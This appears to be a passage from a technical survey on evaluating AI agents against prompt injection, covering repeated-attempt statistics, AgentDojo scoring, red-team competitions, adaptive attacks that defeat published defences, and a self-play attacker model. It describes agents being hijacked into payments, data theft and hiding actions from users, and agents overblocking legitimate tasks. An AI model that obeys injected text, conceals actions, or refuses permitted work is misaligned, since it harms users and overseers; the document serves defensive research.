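An attacker can keep trying, so an agent that resists 99 per cent of individual attempts will probably still fail against a persistent one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

This result assumes that every scenario has the same 1 per cent rate. Suppose instead that half the scenarios have a 2 per cent rate and the other half are immune, so the average is still 1 per cent. In a vulnerable scenario, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so the average across all scenarios is about 43 per cent. After 300 attempts, the attacker succeeds in 95 per cent of scenarios if the rates are equal, but if half are immune, the attacker succeeds in only about 50 per cent, which is the limit for any number of attempts.

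These two agents have the same attack success rate when it is measured as the share of attempts that succeed, but different rates when it is measured as the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds. To tell them apart, a tester has to make repeated attempts in each scenario and record the scenarios in which every attempt fails.

Survival over k attempts can be estimated from repeated runs with the same formula as pass^k, the probability of completing a task k times in a row, by counting each failed attack as a success. If an agent resists the same injection in 24 of 25 runs, the estimated chance that it would resist ten times in a row is C(24, 10) / C(25, 10) = 0.6, so the attacker has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

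In this calculation, the tester should count only attacks that reach their goal, and should measure the user's success separately. If ordinary failures also counted, nearly all agents would appear to collapse under repeated attack.

Kurakin and colleagues report the attack resistance rate (ARR@k), the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds. Against the strongest attacker they tested, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios, but all 320 in only 66 per cent. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34 to 10 per cent. A resistance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports k.

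### Why attempts are not independent

The formula for k attempts assumes that they are independent and have the same chance of success, but real attempts can be correlated. If an agent ignores an injection once, it will probably ignore an identical copy, so resending the same text adds less than trying something new. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) examines this with a small open-weight model summarising a text that contains a planted tool call. The estimated chance of at least one success is 99.6 per cent for ten varied attempts and 93.6 per cent for ten copies of one prompt. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and the model is far weaker than those in commercial agents, so the gap may not be the same size for those agents.

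An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacking program reads the agent's response to a failed injection and revises the text. The original injections, most of which came from real websites, worked on only a few per cent of tasks. After revision, the average success rate across the target agents was 79 per cent. Repeated attempts alone would have produced part of this rise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

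In Kurakin and colleagues' results, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance was 87 per cent after 150 attempts and 66 per cent after 320. If the later attempts had the same chance of success as the first 150, resistance after 320 would have been about 74 per cent (0.87 raised to the power 320/150). It would have been higher still if some scenarios were more vulnerable than others, because the attacker would have succeeded in those early. The lower measured figure suggests that the attacker improved with practice. However, with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap, and the resistance of the two weaker Gemini models with comparable results fell at roughly the rate expected if every attempt had the same chance of success.

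Anyone who reports success over k attempts has to say whether the attacker repeated the same text, sent prepared variations, or revised each attempt after seeing the previous result, because these are different attacks even when k is the same.

### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, provided early evidence on repeated attempts. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which first appeared in January 2025, uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions. The tests used AgentDojo, which pairs an ordinary user task with a malicious task hidden in the data. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet model.

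CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The model was the same in both measurements, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on which attacks the testers had. The new attacks also worked in the three other AgentDojo environments, although the team had not designed them for those.

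In a separate test, CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57 per cent when each attack was tried once and 80 per cent when it was tried up to 25 times. If every attempt had independently had a 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Instead, about a fifth of the attacks, on average, failed every time. Even an attack with a 10 per cent chance per attempt would fail 25 times in a row only 7 per cent of the time, so most of these attacks probably had little or no chance in the scenarios where they failed. The example where half the scenarios are immune shows the same pattern.

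CAISI also warns against relying on the average over the five tasks. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could lead to many further attacks. Sending out large amounts of data succeeded less often, but one success could do far more damage than a stray email. A worst-case measure that counts every successful attack equally does not reflect this difference in damage.

These results are weak evidence about current models because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed injections like those in the original AgentDojo had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. CAISI has since helped analyse the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5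 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants made more than 500 attempts on average for each pairing of a model and a scenario. Even at a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker making independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 92 per cent of pairings. But participants did not spread their efforts evenly, and some pairings had no successful attack, so the per-attempt rate can't be used as a measure of the share of scenarios in which every attack failed.

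Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. CAISI also tests for hijacking when it evaluates particular models, and NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible than those based on leading US models.

### Measuring a worst case over all text

One objection to R_worst is that nobody can compute it. There are more possible texts for even a short email than anyone could test, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* names the "enormous space" of language attacks as a basic difficulty. Carlini and colleagues say much the same about images, where the exact worst case usually can't be computed even though the attacker can make only small changes.

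A test can still give an upper bound on an agent's resistance. If an attacker succeeds in 34 per cent of the tested scenarios, the agent's true resistance in those scenarios, under the same threat model and budget, is at most 66 per cent. A better attacker could succeed more often. If every attack fails, the upper bound is 100 per cent, which could mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker was weak.

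Kurakin and colleagues' results include a clear case of the latter. Three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, and each failed in every scenario within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, its resistance fell to 87 per cent. A tester with only the weaker attackers would have given the model a perfect score on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

Weak attacks can mislead developers too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that any practical attack measures only a substitute for the worst case. A developer who improves a model against that substitute may only make it resist that particular attack. Uesato and colleagues used different attacks to reduce the accuracy of several published image defences to nearly zero.

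Dziemian and colleagues use "upper bound" differently, to describe how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They call it an upper bound because their participants knew more than most real attackers would. It is reasonable to expect fewer successes outside the competition, but the bound isn't strict, since more skilled participants could have succeeded more often under the same rules. Successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were still finding new ones when the competition ended.

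An upper bound on robustness is enough to reject a claim that an agent is robust, and it lets testers compare agents that have faced the same attackers under the same conditions. Testers can also lower the bound by reusing attacks developed against other models. CAISI reports that attacks on the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

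Guaranteeing a minimum level of resistance requires a proof. Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change will fool an image classifier on a particular set of images, but the proof does not cover other images. For agents, the simplest guarantees come from limiting what the agent can do. If an assistant cannot send anything outside the company, no text in its inbox can make it email a file to a stranger.

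## How a prompt-injection test is built and scored

In a prompt injection test, the tester gives an agent a job and plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. The tester then checks whether the agent did the job and whether it obeyed the attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark that CAISI used for its hijacking tests and that many later researchers have reused or extended.

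### One test from start to finish

AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each is an ordinary program that stores data such as emails or account balances and gives the agent tools to read and change that data. When the agent calls the bank's payment tool, the program changes its own records and no real money moves.

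Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Each task comes with a short program that checks whether the agent carried it out.

The attacker's text goes into a placeholder that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo embeds this text in realistic content instead of adding it to the end of a tool's response. An agent that never reads the text hasn't faced an attack, so AgentDojo also stores the tool calls needed to solve each user task and uses them to choose placeholders the agent should reach. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill has to open it, so the bill is a suitable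 place for the text.

A separate function turns the attacker's goal into the text for the placeholder, so a tester can change the wording without changing anything else. The standard attack is a generic message that tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The wording strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. In one experiment, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8 per cent of cases when it named neither the model nor the user, but in only about 23 per cent when it named the wrong model or the wrong user.

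The agent works in its usual loop. It opens the bill, receives the attacker's text along with the amount due, and continues until it gives a final answer. The user task's program then checks the answer and compares the bank's records before and after the run. The injection task's program checks for the transfer to the attacker. Each program returns yes or no.

Debenedetti and colleagues chose ordinary programs for these checks because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. They pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases:

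| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*SecOPD* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, and that all the new cases are in the workspace, which now has 560. Some of the added goals involve stealing large amounts of data and come from a US government version of AgentDojo. According to the US Department of Commerce, that version also fixed bugs and removed some low-quality tasks. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

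### Three rates

Debenedetti and colleagues report three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent "solves the user task correctly, without any adversarial side effects".

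Other writers often omit the condition about side effects. The UK AI Security Institute's implementation of *AgentDojo* describes utility under attack as the share of tasks solved correctly when injections are present. *SecOPD* and *Conartist* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, also count completed user tasks under attack. By this looser definition, an agent that pays the bill succeeds even if it then empties the account. Below, utility under attack has the strict meaning.

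Comparing utility with and without attacks also requires the same mix of tasks in both conditions. Each of the 97 user tasks counts once toward benign utility, but in the security cases a task counts once for every injection task paired with it. Suppose an agent completes half of the workspace tasks and all the others, and attacks have no effect on it. Its benign utility is 77 / 97, or 79 per cent. In the 949 security cases of version 1.2.1, it completes 669, or 70 per cent, because workspace tasks make up a larger share of the total. Dividing the second rate by the first gives about 0.89, which wrongly suggests that the attacks reduced utility. *Render Before Reading* (2026) avoids this problem by removing the injections and running the same list of pairs again, even though this repeats some user tasks.

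### The four outcomes of an attacked run

Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks when nobody attacks, and a tester then runs 100 attacked cases with the same mix of tasks. The two checks divide the runs into four groups:

| | Attacker's goal not reached | Attacker's goal reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| User's task not completed | 15 | 10 | 25 |
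| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The ordinary robustness ratio uses all 75 completed tasks, so it is 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.94. It is this high, even though the agent obeyed the attacker in a quarter of the runs, because it counts as full successes the 15 runs in which the agent completed the user's task and also obeyed the attacker. Siegel (2026), in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, a post for the AI company Scale, calls this combination the most important failure in the company's own tests, because nothing in the task's output shows that anything went wrong.

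A secure-success ratio counts only the 60 runs in which the agent completed the task and the attacker failed:

R_secure = min(utility under attack / benign utility, 1) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

This ratio combines Debenedetti and colleagues' strict definition with the formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for accidents, and is not an established metric. It corrects the main fault of the ordinary ratio but does not distinguish hijacks from harmless failures. An agent with 60 secure successes would also score 0.75 whether its other 40 outcomes were harmless failures or hijacks.

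The attack success rate is (15 + 10) / 100, or 25 per cent. It separates hijacks from harmless failures but does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task. An agent that stops at the start of every run would have an attack success rate of zero but would never complete the task.

The totals alone aren't enough to reconstruct the table. If a tester reports only that the agent completed 75 per cent of tasks under attack and that the attacker succeeded in 25 per cent of runs, the number of secure successes per 100 runs could be anywhere from 50, if the agent completed the user's task in every hijacked run, to 75, if it failed the user's task in all of them. The secure-success ratio could then be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.94, so testers should publish all four counts.

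Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of utility under attack as the "untargeted" attack success rate, which counts any lost task as a success for the attacker. This rate is 40 per cent in the example, but the attacks didn't cause all of those losses, because the agent fails 20 per cent of its tasks even without an attack.

### Partial hijacks and runs that stop

A yes-or-no check counts partly successful attacks as failures. In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to a stranger. The attack success rate against GPT-4o was zero, but the agent often did one of the two things, and even an unwanted hotel booking alone would harm the user.

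*Render Before Reading* reports both a strict and a relaxed score. The strict score counts only attacks in which the model completes the attacker's whole goal with the right details. The relaxed score also counts attempts, such as a call to the attacker's chosen tool with a wrong or missing detail. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found similar attempts in a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without a defence, two current models each had no successful hijacks in 20 cases. When the researcher added a gateway that checks tool calls, it blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. A count of zero successful hijacks therefore does not show that a model ignored every injection.

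Partial hijacks also lower the secure-success ratio. If the agent made an unwanted booking in 6 of the 60 runs in the table's top-left cell, only 54 runs would be free of side effects, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.68.

The 15 runs in which neither the user nor the attacker succeeded may have failed for different reasons. The agent may have made an ordinary mistake, refused the whole task after noticing the injection, or asked the user what to do. A detector may also have ended the run. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that does this whenever it flags a possible injection, and its many false alarms significantly reduced benign utility.

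Stopping can be the right response if the agent explains why, but if one strange sentence can halt the agent, an attacker who only wants to make it useless has succeeded. Testers should keep separate counts of runs in which the agent stopped with an explanation, stopped without one, or tried the task and failed.

General caution can also look like resistance to injection. In one set of trials, *Render Before Reading* reports an attack success rate of zero, but the transcripts show that the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details. It might have put off an equally vague request from its user.

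*CT0* (2026) tested a guard that inspects both tool results and proposed changes. On a selection of AgentDojo tasks, the guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced benign utility, the number of user tasks completed without an attack, from 23 to 13 out of 32. A secure-success ratio can leave out this loss if its denominator is the guarded agent's benign utility. If attacks caused no further losses, the guarded agent would score 1 while completing only 57 per cent as many tasks as the unguarded agent (13 / 23). Dividing by the unguarded agent's benign utility would include the loss in the score.

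Tests on ordinary tasks may still miss some overcautious behaviour, because the data in those tasks contain little that looks suspicious. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, includes approved changes as well as attacks, and reports "overblocking" as a separate rate. A useful agent has to carry out a legitimate change even when it resembles one an attacker might request.

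### What current models score

When AgentDojo appeared in 2024, the best models, when not under attack, completed fewer than 66 per cent of the user tasks, and the standard attack succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. AgentDojo can test for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If an agent completes half of these tasks when asked directly, an attack success rate of 25 per cent means that the attacks succeeded half as often as direct requests.

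Leading models now resist the fixed attacks well. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on all four environments, and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack that arrived in a tool's output. Siegel describes leading proprietary models as nearly immune to standard injections, but reports a 65 per cent attack success rate for DeepSeek V3.2. The fixed attacks can still separate weak models from strong ones, but they can't rank models whose attack success rates are all close to zero.

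A score near zero also applies only to the route the test uses. Sakib and colleagues gave the agent a tool under the attacker's control and put exactly the same text either in the tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. These are the average attack success rates across the four environments:

| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
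|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so a buyer who chose GPT-5.4 over GPT-4.1 based on the usual test might regret it if attackers could edit tool descriptions. The usual test underestimated the higher of the two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, and the large gaps came mainly from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. An attacker also needs more access to change a tool's description than to post a review that the tool returns.

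*ASPI* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's tools, goals and checks but removes one detail from the user's request, so the agent has to ask for it. The attacker's instruction can then arrive with the answer. Siegel reports that attacks on several models succeeded ten times as often under these conditions, and that only Claude Opus 4.7 stayed robust with both complete and incomplete requests. Agents learn to be careful with retrieved documents but tend to treat an answer to their own question as part of the task.

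Changing the tasks can also raise attack success rates. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo but more than four times that on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Its utility under attack fell from about 80 to 53.4 per cent. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) shows that a different class of injection can still hijack GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 on AgentDojo's own tasks. AgentDojo's environments and checks therefore remain useful, but low attack success rates against its original attacks are no longer much evidence that a leading model is robust. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

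### How the setting changes the result

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark for agents that shop online. It runs in a working copy of a shop, where an attacker can write product reviews, ratings and sellers' descriptions. The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and adapted each to 12 product categories, making 264 cases. They ran each case three times on four agents, for 3,168 simulated attacks. Each agent paired one of two browser programs, NanoBrowser or BrowserUse, with one of two models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

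Nine of the templates use direct injection. The rest use indirect injection and account for 1,872 of the runs. Attackers succeeded in 42 to 69 per cent of these runs, depending on the agent. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attackers' success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one in BrowserUse, so a model's result in one program may not hold in another.

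Wang and colleagues also measure how often an attack disrupts the user's task, and combine this with attack success to give four outcomes like those in the table above. They call a run "stealthy parasitism" if the attacker succeeds and the shopping still gets done. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in fewer than 19 per cent of runs. Many victims would therefore have seen a completed order and suspected nothing. A GPT-5 judge scored the runs and agreed with human reviewers about 90 per cent of the time.

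Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. In one experiment, the attacker wanted the agent to buy a particular product. When the product belonged to the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 71 per cent of runs with BrowserUse and 79 per cent with NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, the rates fell to 31 and 28 per cent. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rate fell to 6 per cent for BrowserUse and stayed at 28 per cent for NanoBrowser. In those non-purchase runs, NanoBrowser also failed the user's task 49 per cent of the time, a disruption that the attack success rate does not measure.

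This experiment covers only one type of attack. If StakeBench's pattern holds more widely, tests in which the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request, such as Kurakin and colleagues', may overstate how safe agents are against an attacker who wants something close to that request.

The precision of the user's request may have a similar effect. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user specified the action. An injected instruction can easily pass for part of such an open request.

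Wang and colleagues tested whether surrounding cues affect an attack by changing the star rating on a malicious negative review while keeping its text the same. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 56 per cent of runs when the rating was low, matching the text, and in 19 per cent when it was high, contradicting the text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86 per cent of runs with either rating. GPT-5's apparent cross-checking offers little protection, because the person who writes the review also chooses the rating.

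The attack's position in the run affects whether the agent reaches it. One purchase attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8 per cent of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97.2 per cent of runs that started at the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent often failed before it reached the attack. If the agent was equally vulnerable on arrival in both cases, it reached the instruction in about 73 per cent of the full runs (0.708 / 0.972). The other runs would then be failures to navigate the shop that were scored as resistance. A more capable agent would get lost less often, so its attack success rate could rise even if it followed injections no more readily. Testers can separate these effects by recording whether the agent read the injected text. In the AgentDojo runs in *CT0*, the agents encountered all 64 attacks.

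An injection's position within a single tool response also affects how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o worked best when the injection was near the end of the response, with average success rates of up to 70 per cent.

StakeBench covers one shop, two browser programs and two models that newer versions have since replaced, so its rates are poor estimates for current agents. Its comparisons still show which details of a setting a tester needs to report.

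### Computer-use and coding agents

Computer-use agents control a browser or a whole desktop, usually by clicking and typing as a person would. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites earlier papers that reported attack success rates of 42 to 98 per cent for such agents, and tests whether the same techniques still work. The benchmark has 24 multi-step web tasks and 56 handwritten attack templates, which Saban used in 793 runs.

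None of the 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. With 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate of attacks like these is below 2.6 per cent. Saban also varied the agents' standing instructions and concluded that the resistance comes from the models themselves.

Saban's results differ greatly from StakeBench's, but the two tests used different models, attacks and goals, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. Saban points out that the high rates in earlier papers mostly came from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each test. He attributes much of the remaining gap to wording optimised through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. His own templates were handwritten, so his test doesn't measure how the newer models would cope with optimised text.

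The resistance did not extend to coding agents. These agents can load packages of instructions, called "skills", for particular kinds of work. On SkillBench, a related coding benchmark, handwritten injections in skills succeeded against the same two models up to 100 per cent of the time. Saban concludes that developers have trained the models mainly against browser attacks. Skills may also be more effective places for injections because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, whereas it can treat a web page as information. Sakib and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 fit this explanation, since a tool's description also tells the agent how to act.

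## Attackers that adapt to the system under test

AgentDojo's standard attack and Saban's handwritten templates are fixed attacks, which the tester writes in advance and doesn't change when they fail. A real attacker would rewrite them, and an adaptive attack imitates this by changing based on how the agent or its defence responds.

### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

Any test gives only an upper bound on an agent's resistance, and a fixed list of attacks can set that bound far too high because it includes so few of the possible ones. Published lists also become less useful once developers train models or adjust filters against them, because a low attack success rate may then mean only that the system recognises those particular texts.

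In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran a standard, fixed attack and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the standard attack succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios. The strongest adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1 per cent, with up to 41 attempts per scenario instead of one. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, in a sample of 97 scenarios, the standard attack succeeded in four and the best adaptive attackers in six. The standard attack was therefore a fair guide to how well Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers but a very poor guide for Qwen3.6-35B, and its low success rates against both models gave little indication of this difference.

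*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and updates the approach. People can run the loop by hand, or a search procedure can automate it. A developer can also train a model on many rounds of the loop, so that it begins a new attack with skills from earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues also tried gradient methods, which use a model's internal calculations to choose each token, but they consider these methods unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.

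### Competitions between human attackers

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held the Agent Red Teaming competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes as the largest public event of its kind up to then. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. Each agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow. Participants either typed to the agent or planted text in data it would read, trying to make it break the policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

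They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded, but they eventually made every model break its policy in every scenario. Each of the 968 pairings of a model and a scenario received an average of about 1,860 attempts, of which about 64 succeeded. The 3.4 per cent success rate covers all attempts, including beginners' first guesses, so it understates what a large group with a month and a cash incentive can eventually do.

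Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, but this is per user session rather than per attempt, so it isn't comparable with the 3.4 per cent. Measured by session, indirect injection succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 per cent. For prohibited actions alone, the gap was wider, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. The agents seem to have resisted malicious instructions from users much better than those in tool outputs.

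The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. This collection, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, is itself a fixed list, so Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard with new attacks from later competitions.

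The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, was narrower because it allowed only indirect injection. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions, so readers need to know which denominator a success rate is based on.

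In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the injection and the action, and sometimes on whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. The attack passed only if every score was above 7.

This requirement affected some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 23.7 per cent of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini's overall rate was 17 times that of Opus, but its rate of harmful actions was only about eight times as high. These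 estimates are rough because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one judge.

Attacks on other Anthropic models succeeded in 1.0 per cent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, was 4.8 per cent. Averages like these can hide weak spots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time when it used ordinary tools and 16.2 per cent when it controlled a computer through screenshots.

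Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, and 99.5 per cent of attempts on it failed, but it looks less secure when success is measured by scenario. Participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Both the models' settings and the participants' choices affected these results. To treat all models alike, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of those that offered it. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without, so some models may resist better in normal use. Participants chose their own targets, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect. The organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, which should have reduced any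 bias towards famous models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

### Search procedures that revise failed attempts

A search procedure automates the loop, so a tester can test every system against the same attacker with the same number of attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, one language model writes new injections based on selected earlier ones and the feedback on them. Another scores the results, and a database keeps the most promising candidates for the next round. Separately, they trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning as it attacked, using 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item.

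They tried these attacks on 12 published defences, choosing the method they expected to work best in each case. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks, for example, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. The makers of Data Sentinel had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The adaptive attacks gave very different results:

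| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted text with markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
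| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Each uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

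These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on roughly the benchmark its developers had used. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaking, not prompt injection. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

The attackers had large amounts of computing power, and those attacking the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. These advantages may be unrealistic, but Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They therefore follow Kerckhoffs' principle and also assume that the attacker has ample resources. Their results show that these defences don't stop a determined attacker, but not how much harder each one makes an attack. They accept that detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attacks.

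The MELON results give one measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON compares a normal run with a second run in which the agent is asked only to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the cause is probably an injection. Without a description of MELON, the search found injections that happened to work only in the normal run, and succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With MELON's description and code, it produced injections designed to work only in the normal run, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Keeping the method secret would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

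The same study included a competition in which more than 500 people faced 40 challenges, each combining a defence, a model and an AgentDojo task, and participants beat all 40. On a selected subset, the search procedure succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the participants together succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of security, since people found attacks in the 31 per cent of cases where the search failed. The comparison doesn't show that an average person is a better attacker than the search procedure, because it sets hundreds of people against one program.

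Search can also produce false successes. If a language model scores the attacks, the program may find text that gets a high score by fooling the scorer instead of the agent. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Models trained to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to find prompt injections. The company built it from GPT-5.5 through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and several defenders train against one another (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

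Each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of the defenders. The training program chooses a place for the attack, usually the response from one tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red can see some of the context, typically the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It writes a draft to a file, tests it on the defender and revises it based on the result. It submits a final version when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time. The defender then encounters this version partway through its task and continues from there.

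GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack reaches the goal and obeys the rules. Automatic checks give zero to an attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by both resisting the attack and completing the user's task. This matches the strict version of utility under attack, and it discourages a defender from protecting itself by refusing the task. The program then updates both models. As the defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones to keep earning rewards.

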